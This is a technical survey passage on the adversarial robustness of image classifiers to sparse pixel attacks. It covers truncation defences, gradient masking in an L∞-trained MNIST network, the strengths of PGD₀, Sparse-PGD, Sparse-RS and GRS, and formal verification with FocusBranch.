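The best possible defence against sparse attacks alone is known in another simple model, studied by Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*. Every feature is Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the label, and the attacker can set k features to any values. Linear classifiers fail completely even at k = 1, because one extreme value can outweigh all the others.

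Their remedy, truncation, multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which add up to 1.2, and an attacker changes the first to −100. The ordinary sum becomes negative, but truncation with k = 1 removes the −100 and the 0.4, leaving a sum of 0.3, so the answer stays correct. Delgosha and colleagues prove that the truncated sum under attack differs from the ordinary clean sum by at most 8k times the largest clean product. This bound doesn't depend on how extreme the attacker's values are, and it is smaller when no single clean product is large.

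Suppose every feature has a mean of ±1/√d and independent noise with standard deviation 1, and an attacker can change k features. As d grows, truncation completely cancels the effect of the attack if k grows more slowly than about √d. If k grows faster, no classifier does better than guessing. Each feature of a positive example is only slightly more likely to be positive than negative, so the attacker can give each feature the same distribution for both labels by replacing the surplus positive values with random numbers. This takes about 0.8√d changes, or roughly 80 when d is 10,000. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) proves the same limit for many other kinds of independent noise.

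For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, close to the 60 values in twenty pixels. This match is weak evidence about real images, because the theorem establishes only how the limit grows with d, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

### What truncation costs

When some features are stronger than others, the best defence uses truncation and also ignores the strongest features. In one of Delgosha and colleagues' examples, the first feature has a mean of d^(−1/3) and the others have means proportional to d^(−1/2). Ignoring the first feature raises the number of changes a classifier can withstand from nearly d^(1/3) to nearly d^(1/2). If d is one million, d^(1/3) is 100 and d^(1/2) is 1,000.

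Ignoring one feature among so many barely reduces accuracy, but the loss can be much larger. In another example, the signal is divided equally among groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more features, so features in smaller groups are stronger. To withstand about d^(1/4) changes, the classifier must ignore the features that provide half of the signal, measured by their squared means. This raises its error on clean examples from 15.9% to 24.0%.

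Choosing which features to ignore also takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) therefore replace this step with adversarial training on sparse attacks. They prove that combining this training with truncation is still optimal in the Gaussian model as d grows, provided the noise in different features is independent. Truncation itself adds little computation, since for a fixed k the extra work per unit in the network's first layer grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

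The experiments tested truncation with k = 10 on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. All four networks in the next table were adversarially trained on sparse attacks. The test attack was a random search that used 5,000 queries per image and could set pixels far outside their normal range.

| Images | Truncation | Clean accuracy | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
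| Digits | Yes | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR | No | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR | Yes | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

Truncation roughly doubled robust accuracy against eight-pixel attacks on CIFAR and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Most of the drop from the original clean accuracy of about 91% came with adversarial training, which both CIFAR networks had. The robust accuracies are probably too high, however. The truncated CIFAR network's accuracy against eight-pixel attacks fell from 70.7% with 300 queries to 61.3% with 1,000 and 53.1% with 5,000, so a longer search would probably have lowered it further.

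### Why truncation does not stop dense attacks

Beliaev and colleagues tested only sparse attacks, and the Gaussian model gives little reason to expect truncation to help against dense ones. A dense attacker can shift the mean of every feature by ε. As *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) points out, a classifier's error on the shifted data is therefore a lower bound on its robust error. If all the means are ±1/√d, a shift of 1/√d brings them to zero and leaves no information about the label. With 10,000 features, the shift is only 0.01 per feature. It doesn't make any individual value look extreme, so discarding extreme values doesn't help.

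A classifier must drop its weakest features to be robust to dense changes, but may have to drop its strongest to be robust to sparse ones. The same paper shows that the best classifier against a dense attack is the one that would be best on clean data if the class means were moved as close together as the attacker's budget allows. With independent noise, this removes features whose means are smaller than ε, much as L∞ training does in logistic regression.

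In Tramèr and Boneh's model, a truncated classifier that ignored x₀ could withstand many changed features, but shifting the weak features by 2η would still make it misclassify nearly all examples. Theorem 1 covers every classifier, including truncated ones.

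## How an L∞-trained digit classifier hides its weakness

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem concerns an artificial data model. The best-known L∞-trained classifier of real images, a network for handwritten digits, is also weak against sparse changes. The usual gradient-based attacks made it look robust to such changes, and researchers took almost two years to explain why.

### From an open challenge to four pixels

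The digits come from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images with white strokes (1) on a black background (0). Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on them with L∞ changes of up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. They also reported good accuracy against L2 changes of size 4.5. Changes of that size could confuse a person too, and are about as large as turning twenty black pixels white. The network therefore seemed robust well beyond the limit used in training, but the L2 test relied on PGD.

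Mądry's group published the network and challenged others to fool it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, considered this limit unrealistic and dropped it. Their attack, EAD, searches for the change δ that minimises

$$c\,f(x+\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where f falls as a wrong class pulls ahead, until its lead reaches a chosen size. The L1 term keeps most pixels unchanged. Without it (β = 0), EAD is the same as an L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner.

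Sharma and Chen used three undefended networks to compute changes to 1,000 test images, then tested the changed images on the L∞-trained network without using its gradients.

| Required lead on the undefended networks | Fooled, with L1 term | Average L1 size | Fooled, without L1 term | Average L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 4.9% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 71.3% | 51.0 |
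| 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 99.1% | 78.7 |

With the L1 term, the attack fooled the classifier on more images with smaller total changes. The largest change to any one pixel averaged 0.8 or more, far above the challenge's limit. Even the smallest total changes in the table add up to the equivalent of turning about nineteen pixels from black to white.

Training with a larger L∞ limit did not fix the weakness. When Sharma and Chen repeated the training with limits of 0.4 and above, accuracy fell to 10% or 11% even on clean images, about what a classifier gets by always predicting the same digit.

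*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) offered an early clue that the reported L2 robustness was also too high. On one image of a zero, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change of L2 size 4.4 after 1,000 iterations but only 2.1 after 10,000. The paper attributes the slow progress to gradients close to zero.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) then attacked the public network without gradients. Their Pointwise attack turns random pixels black or white until the network gives a wrong answer. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the answer stays wrong, until it can restore no more. They also used the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the answer wrong.

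In the table below, the median size is the size of the change needed to fool the network on half the images. Robust accuracy is for changes to 12 pixels in the first two rows and for changes with an L2 size of 1.5 in the others.

| Attack | Undefended, median size | Undefended, robust accuracy | L∞-trained, median size | L∞-trained, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random black and white pixels | 44 pixels | 91% | 13.5 pixels | 56% |
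| Pointwise | 9 pixels | 19% | 4 pixels | 0% |
| PGD, L2 | 1.1 | 13% | 4.8 | 88% |
| Boundary, L2 | 1.2 | 21% | 1.4 | 37% |

Four pixels are about half a percent of the image. L∞ training made this network easier to fool with sparse changes, whereas on photographs it usually makes networks somewhat harder to fool. Against L2 attacks, the network was slightly more robust than the undefended one, but far less robust than PGD results had suggested.

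### Filters that act as thresholds

Mądry and colleagues had already found the key to this in the network's first layer. That layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines neighbouring pixels. After L∞ training, the network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time. For one of the group's networks, Tramèr and Boneh give the three filters as approximately

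$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first two filters output zero for any pixel darker than 0.3, and the third does the same for any pixel darker than 0.7. As a black background pixel gets brighter, their outputs change as follows.

| Pixel value | First filter | Second filter | Third filter |
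|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

A dense attacker can raise the pixel to 0.3 at most, which leaves all three filters off. An attacker with an L1, L2 or L0 budget can raise it to 0.5 or 1 and switch some of them on. But even if a white dot at this pixel would change the network's answer, the derivative of each filter's output starts at zero, because making a black pixel slightly brighter has no effect. The same is true at almost every background pixel, whether or not a dot there would change the answer, so a first-order attack has no way to identify which pixels to change. The derivative is still zero at a brightness of 0.29, so small trial steps don't help either.

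The other 29 filters still respond slightly to pixel values below 0.3, but their weights are tiny, and their gradients poorly predict what happens once the large filters switch on. Pixels in the white strokes have useful gradients because the large filters are already on there. A first-order attack can therefore find which parts of a digit to erase, but not where to add new strokes.

The Pointwise attack avoids the problem because it sets pixels to black or white and checks the classifier's output. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images in the directions found by a gradient-based and a gradient-free attack. The loss was nearly flat and then jumped abruptly. The gradient-free attack found the jump in a direction at right angles to the one that PGD explored.

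The network learned these thresholds during L∞ training. Mądry and colleagues also tried building the features they had observed into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), however, reports that at a smaller limit of 0.1, adding a thresholding layer without otherwise changing the network or its training gave nearly the best L∞ robustness then known.

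### What each attack finds

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design on L∞ changes of up to 0.3 and attacked it on 1,000 images. For L1 they used a budget of 10, enough to turn ten black pixels white. Their gradient-based L1 attack, SLIDE, changes the pixels with the largest derivatives by equal amounts at each step, then brings the total change back within the budget. "All attacks" counts an image only if the network still classifies it correctly under every attack they ran with that budget, including some that the table omits.

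| Budget | Attack | Uses gradients | Undefended | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 10 | SLIDE | Yes | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| L1, 10 | Pointwise | No | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| L1, 10 | All attacks | – | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| L2, 2 | PGD | Yes | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| L2, 2 | Boundary | No | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| L2, 2 | All attacks | – | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| L∞, 0.3 | PGD | Yes | 0.0% | 91.1% |
| L∞, 0.3 | Boundary Attack++ | No | 13.0% | 98.5% |

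The gradient-based attacks are always stronger than the others on the undefended network, but they are weaker for L1 and L2 on the L∞-trained network. A researcher who ran only SLIDE would conclude that L∞ training had raised L1 robustness from 13.0% to 66.9%, when it had made no measurable difference.

Under an L2 PGD attack, the L∞-trained network even scores higher than a network trained on L2 changes, which keeps 74.7% accuracy. Under all L2 attacks, however, the L2-trained network keeps 71.8% and the L∞-trained one 11.3%. A network can therefore do better against first-order attacks by masking its gradients than by becoming robust. The same problem arises when developers train on several norms at once.

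### Vulnerability without masking, and masking without vulnerability

The network's vulnerability to sparse changes and the failure of first-order attacks to reveal it can each occur without the other. The undefended network, for example, is just as vulnerable to L1 changes, but SLIDE, a first-order attack, reveals this immediately.

A classifier without useful gradients can still resist sparse attacks. Schott and colleagues built one that rounds every pixel to black or white and then picks the digit class whose learned model best accounts for the image. The rounding removes the useful gradients, but gradient-free attacks had to change a median of 36 pixels to fool it. When the attacks could change only 12 pixels, it still classified 82% of images correctly.

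Thresholds alone do not seem to cause the vulnerability either. Schott and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on rounded images, and fooling it required changing a median of 11 pixels, compared with 9 for the undefended network and 4 for the L∞-trained one. The L∞-trained network may be easier to fool because it relies on fewer pixels, but these experiments did not measure that.

Some gradient-based attacks do reveal the weakness. FAB, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), treats the boundary between two classes as flat and steps towards the nearest point on it. Each time it crosses the real boundary, it shrinks the change to the image by moving a tenth of the way back to the original, then continues. The attack uses the gradient's direction but not its length, so a tiny gradient does not slow it down.

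On Mądry's public network, PGD with an L1 budget of 10 left 70.3% robust accuracy, while FAB left 2.4%. With an L2 budget of 2, PGD left 57.8% and FAB left 0.2%. FAB needed many starts, and with one instead of 100 it left 49.3% in L1. The undefended network kept 8.4% under the 100-start L1 attack, so L∞ training slightly reduced robustness on this test too.

The gradient-based attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from a real image of a different class and follows the decision boundary towards the original image. At the start, many of the pixels that matter are probably above the threshold, where the gradients are informative. The attack fooled the network with a median L2 change of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

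### Why the L∞ result holds

The same thresholds that defeat first-order attacks in L1 and L2 barely hinder PGD in L∞. Within a limit of 0.3, a black pixel cannot rise above 0.3 and a white pixel cannot fall below 0.7, so neither crosses a threshold. As Tramèr and Boneh explain, the loss is then flat but smooth for most changes the attack can make. PGD can follow such a loss because it ignores the size of each derivative.

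Other attacks support the result. On the public network at 0.3, PGD left 87.6% of images correctly classified, FAB 88.5%, and a third gradient-based attack 87.2%, so the attacks whose results differed by almost 70 points in L1 differ by only about a point in L∞. Schott and colleagues ran a wider set of L∞ attacks, some of which estimated gradients from the network's outputs, and 88% of images were still correctly classified under every attack. These figures are still upper bounds, but they are only slightly below the original 89.3%.

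PGD also finds L∞ adversarial examples when the budget is slightly larger. The public network's robust accuracy under PGD falls to 64.7% at a limit of 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35, once black pixels can cross the first threshold. This sudden fall suggests that masking had not hidden many L∞ adversarial examples from PGD.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree that the network is free of masking in L∞. They argue that it has overfitted to PGD, so its gradients are small but correct at real images and turn in unhelpful directions as soon as an attack moves away from those images. An overfitted network should be weak against attacks that work differently, yet FAB found no more adversarial examples than PGD at a limit of 0.3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that a simple nearest-neighbour classifier keeps 78% accuracy on single-step adversarial examples that reduce the L∞-trained network to 39%.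 But that test used a limit of 0.5, well outside the training budget, where nobody expects the network to be robust.

### Digits and photographs

Thresholds work on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so the network can ignore small differences in brightness and still recognise the digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that rounds every pixel at 0.5 and so withstands L∞ changes of almost 0.5. This classifier also ignores some changes that make a person see a different digit. In a photograph, pixels take every value from 0 to 1, so some lie close to any threshold, and the differences that a threshold removes may help identify the object.

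Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how much pixel values affect robustness. They pushed the values in CIFAR-10 images towards 0 or 1, then trained and attacked networks on the altered images. One setting, which changes 0.6 to 0.91 and 0.4 to 0.09, raised the L∞-trained networks' robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7%, but lowered their clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0%. Much stronger alterations also reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, probably because they destroyed information. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits, which creates more grey pixels, made L∞ robustness harder to achieve.

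These gains do not carry over to the original photographs, because the alteration magnifies small changes. If an attacker raises a mid-grey pixel by 8/255, its value after the alteration goes from 0.5 to 0.85. Ding and colleagues also tested only L∞ attacks, so their results show why thresholds are so useful on digits, but not whether near-binary photographs would lead to the same masking.

On clothing pictures the same size as MNIST digits, L∞ training gave a robust accuracy of 65.3% when the pictures were greyscale and 86.6% when they were reduced to black and white outlines, even though ordinary training was more accurate on the greyscale versions. Image size therefore does not explain the difference in robustness.

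Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results suggest that L∞-trained photograph classifiers do not hide their weakness in this way. Under an L1 budget of 2000/255, their L∞-trained network kept 19.4% accuracy against SLIDE, 17.6% against EAD and 52.7% against Pointwise. SLIDE and EAD, which use gradients, were much stronger than Pointwise, as gradient-based attacks were on the undefended digit network. The photograph network was still vulnerable, so L∞ training can leave this weakness even without threshold filters to mask it. First-order attacks can still fail on photographs for other reasons.

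## Why sparse robustness is easily overestimated

Sparse attacks on photograph classifiers can fail even without threshold filters, because the search is hard. The attacker must choose which pixels to change and their new colours, and the gradient often cannot predict the effect of a full change to a pixel. Weak attacks therefore miss many adversarial examples. For one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, measured robust accuracy when an attack may change twenty pixels ranges from 52.6% to 5.3%, depending on the attack.

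### Why the gradient misjudges a pixel

Because an L0 budget is not convex, an attacker who has changed all k allowed pixels cannot gradually undo one change while introducing another. The attacker has to switch directly from one set of pixels to another, but the gradient describes only how the loss changes close to the current image.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the error for a single pixel. Let v be the change to the pixel's C colour values, g the gradient of the margin with respect to those values, and Δm the true change in the margin. If g changes by at most λ for each unit of L2 change in the pixel, then

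$$|\Delta m-g\cdot v|\;\le\;\frac{\lambda\|v\|_2^2}{2}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

The prediction g·v assumes that the gradient stays constant as the pixel changes. After a fraction t of the change, the gradient may have changed by λt‖v‖, which can alter the margin's rate of change by λt‖v‖². Averaged over the whole change, the prediction can therefore be off by λ‖v‖²/2. No colour value can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C, which is 3 for a colour pixel.

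Suppose λ is 0.4 and the gradient predicts that a new colour will lower the margin by 0.5. The error can be as large as 1.5λ, or 0.6, so the margin may fall by 1.1 or rise by 0.1. The bound guarantees a fall only if the predicted decrease exceeds 1.5λ. It guarantees that one pixel is better than another with the same λ only if the first pixel's predicted decrease is larger by more than 3λ.

A dense change can be as large in L2 as a full change to one pixel. But a dense attack builds up that change in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, while a sparse attack often makes the full change to a pixel in one step.

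### Following the gradient: PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD

Croce and Hein adapted PGD to sparse changes. Their attack, PGD₀, moves every colour value along the gradient of the loss and clips the results to the valid range. It then keeps the changes to the k pixels that bring the image closest to the unclipped result, and restores the others. For a greyscale pixel with original value x, value y after the gradient step and value z after clipping, keeping the change reduces the squared distance by (y − x)² − (y − z)². For a colour pixel, the attack adds up the reductions for the three values.

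This rule favours pixels that the attack has already changed. Suppose two pixels both started at 0.2, and earlier steps have raised one of them to 1. If the next step raises both by 0.3, the proposed values are 1.3 and 0.5, and the gains are 1.12 and 0.09. The unchanged pixel would have to move by more than 1.1 in a single step to overtake the other. Zhong and Liu report that PGD₀ often gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss, and this may be one reason why.

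Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours by writing the change as

$$\delta=p\odot m$$

Here p holds a possible change for every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each of k pixels and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The attack updates p much as PGD does for an L∞ budget, moving each value by 0.25 according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to it, within the valid range. Every pixel also has a score, which rises if, according to the gradient, applying more of that pixel's change in p would increase the loss. The k pixels with the highest scores form the next mask. If the mask stays the same for three steps, the attack draws new random scores.

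A pixel's score can therefore build up over several steps before the pixel enters the mask. The projected version of the attack updates the stored colours of only the k pixels in the mask, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates the stored colours of every pixel, which prepares those outside the mask to enter it.

Zhong and Liu tested these parts on an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network, allowing the attack to change up to twenty pixels. Robust accuracy was 49.4% under PGD₀ without restarts. Separating p from m weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the gradual scores then lowered it to 33.9%, and redrawing them when the mask stalled lowered it to 18.1%.

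### Testing every change: Sparse-RS and GRS

PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD accept every step, even one that lowers the loss. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a random search that ignores the gradient and keeps only improvements. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random. At each step it restores some of these pixels, gives the same number of new ones random extreme colours, and runs the network. It keeps the new set only if the margin has fallen. (On robust networks, Zhong and Liu use the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin.) With their settings, the search at first replaces 16 of 20 pixels at a time, and later only one or two.

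The non-convex budget does not hinder the search, because every candidate changes k pixels by construction. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows with a simple model that the search can also succeed with purely random proposals. In this model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack on 20 pixels succeeds once 10 of them are helpful. Drawing all 20 at random each time takes about 70 million tries.

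A search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements takes about 300 steps on average. When the set contains no helpful pixels, about one random swap in 20 adds one. When it contains nine, a swap must add one of the 41 remaining helpful pixels and remove one of the 11 unhelpful ones, which happens about once in 45 tries. This estimate assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of which other pixels are in the set.

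Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) combines the two approaches. It runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, and each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, sAA can use the equivalent of up to 70,000 forward passes per image.

GRS combines gradient guidance with random search and uses at most 30,000 units of computation. For each unused pixel, it first predicts how far the margin would fall if each colour channel were set to whichever extreme, 0 or 1, lowers the margin more. Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the margin's derivatives are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. GRS would lower red and blue to 0 and raise green to 1, for a predicted decrease of 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.32. It also estimates how much each pixel already in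 the set contributes to the attack.

GRS then draws pixels to add and remove at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). For an added pixel, z is the number of standard deviations by which its predicted decrease exceeds the average. For a removed pixel, z is higher the less the pixel contributes. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel with z = 2 is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses T = 1 for removals, so a pixel with z = 2 is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

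GRS uses the gradient to choose colours for the new pixels, then runs the network. It keeps the swap only if the true margin falls. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again, because the gradient has not changed and would keep leading to the same choice.

### One network under eight attacks

The next table shows how Zhong and Liu's results for one L∞-trained network depend on the attack. The network is the PreActResNet-18 trained with generated images, which classifies 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each attack could change twenty pixels.

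| Attack | Uses gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | Yes | 52.6% |
| SAIF | Yes | 40.4% |
| CornerSearch (1,000 images) | No | 26.7% |
| PGD₀ | Yes | 25.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Yes | 15.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | Yes | 9.0% |
| Sparse-RS | No | 6.1% |
| sAA | Both | 5.3% |

The network appears to keep 60% of its correct answers under SparseFool, but only 6% under sAA. SparseFool has no fixed limit on the number of pixels it changes, so Zhong and Liu had to cut its changes down to twenty pixels, which weakened them considerably. SAIF works within the limit and also separates the mask from the colours, but it updates them with a different optimisation method and tends to get stuck.

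GRS lowers the measured robust accuracy further. On 2,000 of the test images, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports 6.3% under sAA, 4.6% under GRS, and 3.8% when counting only images that withstand both.

A weak attack can also make the less robust of two networks look more robust. Under PGD₀, the L∞-trained WideResNet with a modified loss has 29.3% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for an L2-trained WideResNet with data augmentation. Under the stronger sAA, the order reverses, with 6.1% for the L∞-trained network and 14.1% for the L2-trained one.

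The choice of attack can reverse the apparent effect of L∞ training. Croce and Hein attacked 500 MNIST images, changing up to fifteen pixels in each. Under SparseFool, the undefended network's accuracy was 41.2%, and that of Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained network was 96.0%. Under CornerSearch, the undefended network's accuracy was 9.2% and the L∞-trained network's was 0.0%. SparseFool misses the L∞-trained network's weakness because it relies on gradients, which the network's threshold filters obscure. CornerSearch doesn't need gradients.

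### Where random search beats the gradient

Sparse-RS was stronger than both versions of Sparse-PGD on all four of Zhong and Liu's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks when the attacks could change twenty pixels. On all four L2-trained networks and both L1-trained ones, the better version of Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS. The later study found the same pattern on the L∞- and L2-trained networks that both studies tested, but not on its L∞-trained XCiT, whose accuracy was 16.3% under Sparse-RS and 9.7% under Sparse-PGD.

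Which attack is stronger also depends on how many pixels it can change. On the three L∞-trained ResNets for ImageNet, Sparse-RS was stronger at 20 pixels and Sparse-PGD at 100. Zhong and Liu suggest that random search does best with few pixels because there are fewer combinations to search.

Random search can beat a gradient attack even when the gradient is useful, because the attack may use it poorly. In Croce and colleagues' tests of 24-pixel attacks, an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 31.3% accuracy under the gradient attack PGD₀ and 14.3% under the random search Sparse-RS, while an L1-trained one kept 27.3% and 19.0%. Random search therefore seemed better on these kinds of network too, until Sparse-PGD made better use of the gradient.

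*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts changes in the margin. It ran a search similar to GRS on separate images and stopped just before step 1,000. It then tried every possible additional pixel, in the colour chosen using the gradient, and compared the predicted change in the margin with the true one.

The correlation mentioned earlier was only 0.10 to 0.28 for nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and −0.09 for an undefended one. On ImageNet, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.04 for four L∞-trained networks and was −0.21 for an undefended one. For the L∞-trained network in the table above, the top 0.1% of pixels had a predicted effect of −0.46 on the margin but a true effect of only −0.07.

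The gradient is somewhat more useful for choosing a colour. On the same nine CIFAR-10 networks, the colour it indicated was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet, it was the best in 15% to 23% of cases.

These measurements come from images that were still correctly classified after hundreds of attack steps, when the search had already found many of the easy improvements. The gradient was more useful earlier in the search. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the search accepted gradient-guided swaps 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as purely random ones just before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often just before step 1,000.

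### The budget's shape or the network's curvature

Zhong and Liu describe the advantage of random search on L∞-trained networks as gradient masking, which they attribute to the non-convex budget. A gradient-based attack must repeatedly project its changes back to k pixels, and the projected step can point in a very different direction from the gradient.

The non-convex shape of the L0 budget cannot be the whole explanation. The budget is just as non-convex for a linear score, yet there the gradient identifies the best attack immediately, because the attacker only has to rank pixels by how much each can lower the score. The shape also doesn't explain why Sparse-PGD beats random search on L2-trained networks but loses to it on most L∞-trained ones, since the budget is the same for both kinds of network.

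*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead attributes the failures to the curvature of the margin and to the rule for accepting steps. When the margin curves sharply, the gradient mispredicts the effect of full pixel changes, and an attack that accepts every step has no protection from these errors. Changing GRS to accept every swap raised robust accuracy on the L∞-trained network in the table from 4.6% to 26.1%. Across the CIFAR-10 networks in this test, the rise was between 11.5 and 29.2 points.

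That experiment probably overstates how much Sparse-PGD loses by accepting every step. Projected Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, yet it left only 9.4% accuracy on the same images. GRS chooses its swaps partly at random, so without the test against the true margin, little stops it from discarding good pixels.

Differences between networks support the curvature account better. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD beat the random search Sparse-RS on the five networks where the gradient best estimated how much each changed pixel contributed, with rank correlations of at least 0.36. Random search won on the other seven, where the correlation was at most 0.25. An attack that misjudges these contributions will tend to drop the wrong pixels. The ImageNet results fit this pattern less well, because the correlation was about 0.64 on the L∞-trained ResNet-50s and random search still won at 50 pixels.

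A non-convex budget forces the attacker to jump between sets of pixels, and curvature makes the results of those jumps hard to predict. These two explanations don't fully explain one result, which the study leaves open. In a network trained on sparse changes, the gradient ranked new pixels worse than chance, yet GRS lowered robust accuracy further than Sparse-RS did, to 58.0% compared with 61.4%.

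### Judging a claim of sparse robustness

A credible robust accuracy counts an image as robust only if it survives both a strong gradient-based attack and a gradient-free search. Using only one can greatly overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse changes kept 75.0% accuracy under the better version of Sparse-PGD, which is gradient-based, but 35.2% under Sparse-RS, which is gradient-free. Sparse-PGD was the stronger attack on the L∞-trained XCiT for ImageNet, which kept 15.8% accuracy at 100 pixels, compared with 34.0% under Sparse-RS.

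Good results against the attack used in training are especially weak evidence of sparse robustness. Zhong and Liu tested a network trained on sparse changes generated by PGD₀. At twenty pixels, its accuracy was 61.1% under PGD₀ but only 4.5% under sAA.

Stopping an attack too early also makes a network look more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS is very weak with fewer than about 100 queries, and that it was still breaking more images when they stopped it at 10,000. Extending an earlier version of GRS from 10,000 to 23,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy of the L∞-trained network in the table from 4.3% to 3.6%. Two runs of 10,000 steps with different random starts lowered it to 3.3%. If robust accuracy is still falling at the last step, the reported figure is higher than the network's true robust accuracy.

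Robust accuracy also depends on whether the attacker's limit counts pixels or single colour values. Croce and colleagues tested one L1-trained network both ways with Sparse-RS. Its robust accuracy was 19.0% when the attacker could change 24 pixels, but 61.7% when the attacker could change 24 colour values, which can come from as few as eight pixels.

### What verification can prove

Since attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a lower bound requires a proof that no allowed change can fool the network.

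A verifier usually looks for such a proof by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. This gives a linear function that never exceeds the true margin within the budget. The verifier can compute this function's minimum exactly, because the worst sparse attack on a linear score changes the k pixels that can lower it most. A positive minimum proves that the image is safe, but a negative one is inconclusive because the linear approximation may be too loose.

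FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, divides the problem into smaller ones. If attacks can change up to five pixels, it might first check only those that change one particular pixel. The approximation is then tighter, and a single proof rules out about 16 billion of the possible sets of five pixels in a digit image. If the proof fails, FocusBranch can fix a second pixel, then a third. It can also start with a larger group of pixels, require that some of the changes fall within it, and divide the group into smaller overlapping ones. Once all five pixels are fixed, an exact solver determines whether any choice of colours for those pixels fools the network.

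Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks, mostly on 100 images each of digits or clothing, with a 30-minute time limit for nearly all of them. They first excluded images with a known successful attack. Of the remaining cases, the verifier FocusBranch proved 99.8% safe at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five (641 of 740) and about 57% at six. The earlier verifier by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved 375 of the 740 five-pixel cases.

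Robust accuracy, which these percentages do not measure directly, lies between the percentage of images proved safe and the percentage that attacks fail to break. For one digit network with 1,000 neurons, attacks at three pixels failed to break 91 of 100 images, and FocusBranch proved all 91 safe, so robust accuracy on the 100 images is exactly 91%. At five pixels, attacks failed to break 68 images and FocusBranch proved 47 safe, so robust accuracy is between 47% and 68%. At six pixels, the range widens to between 13% and 59%.

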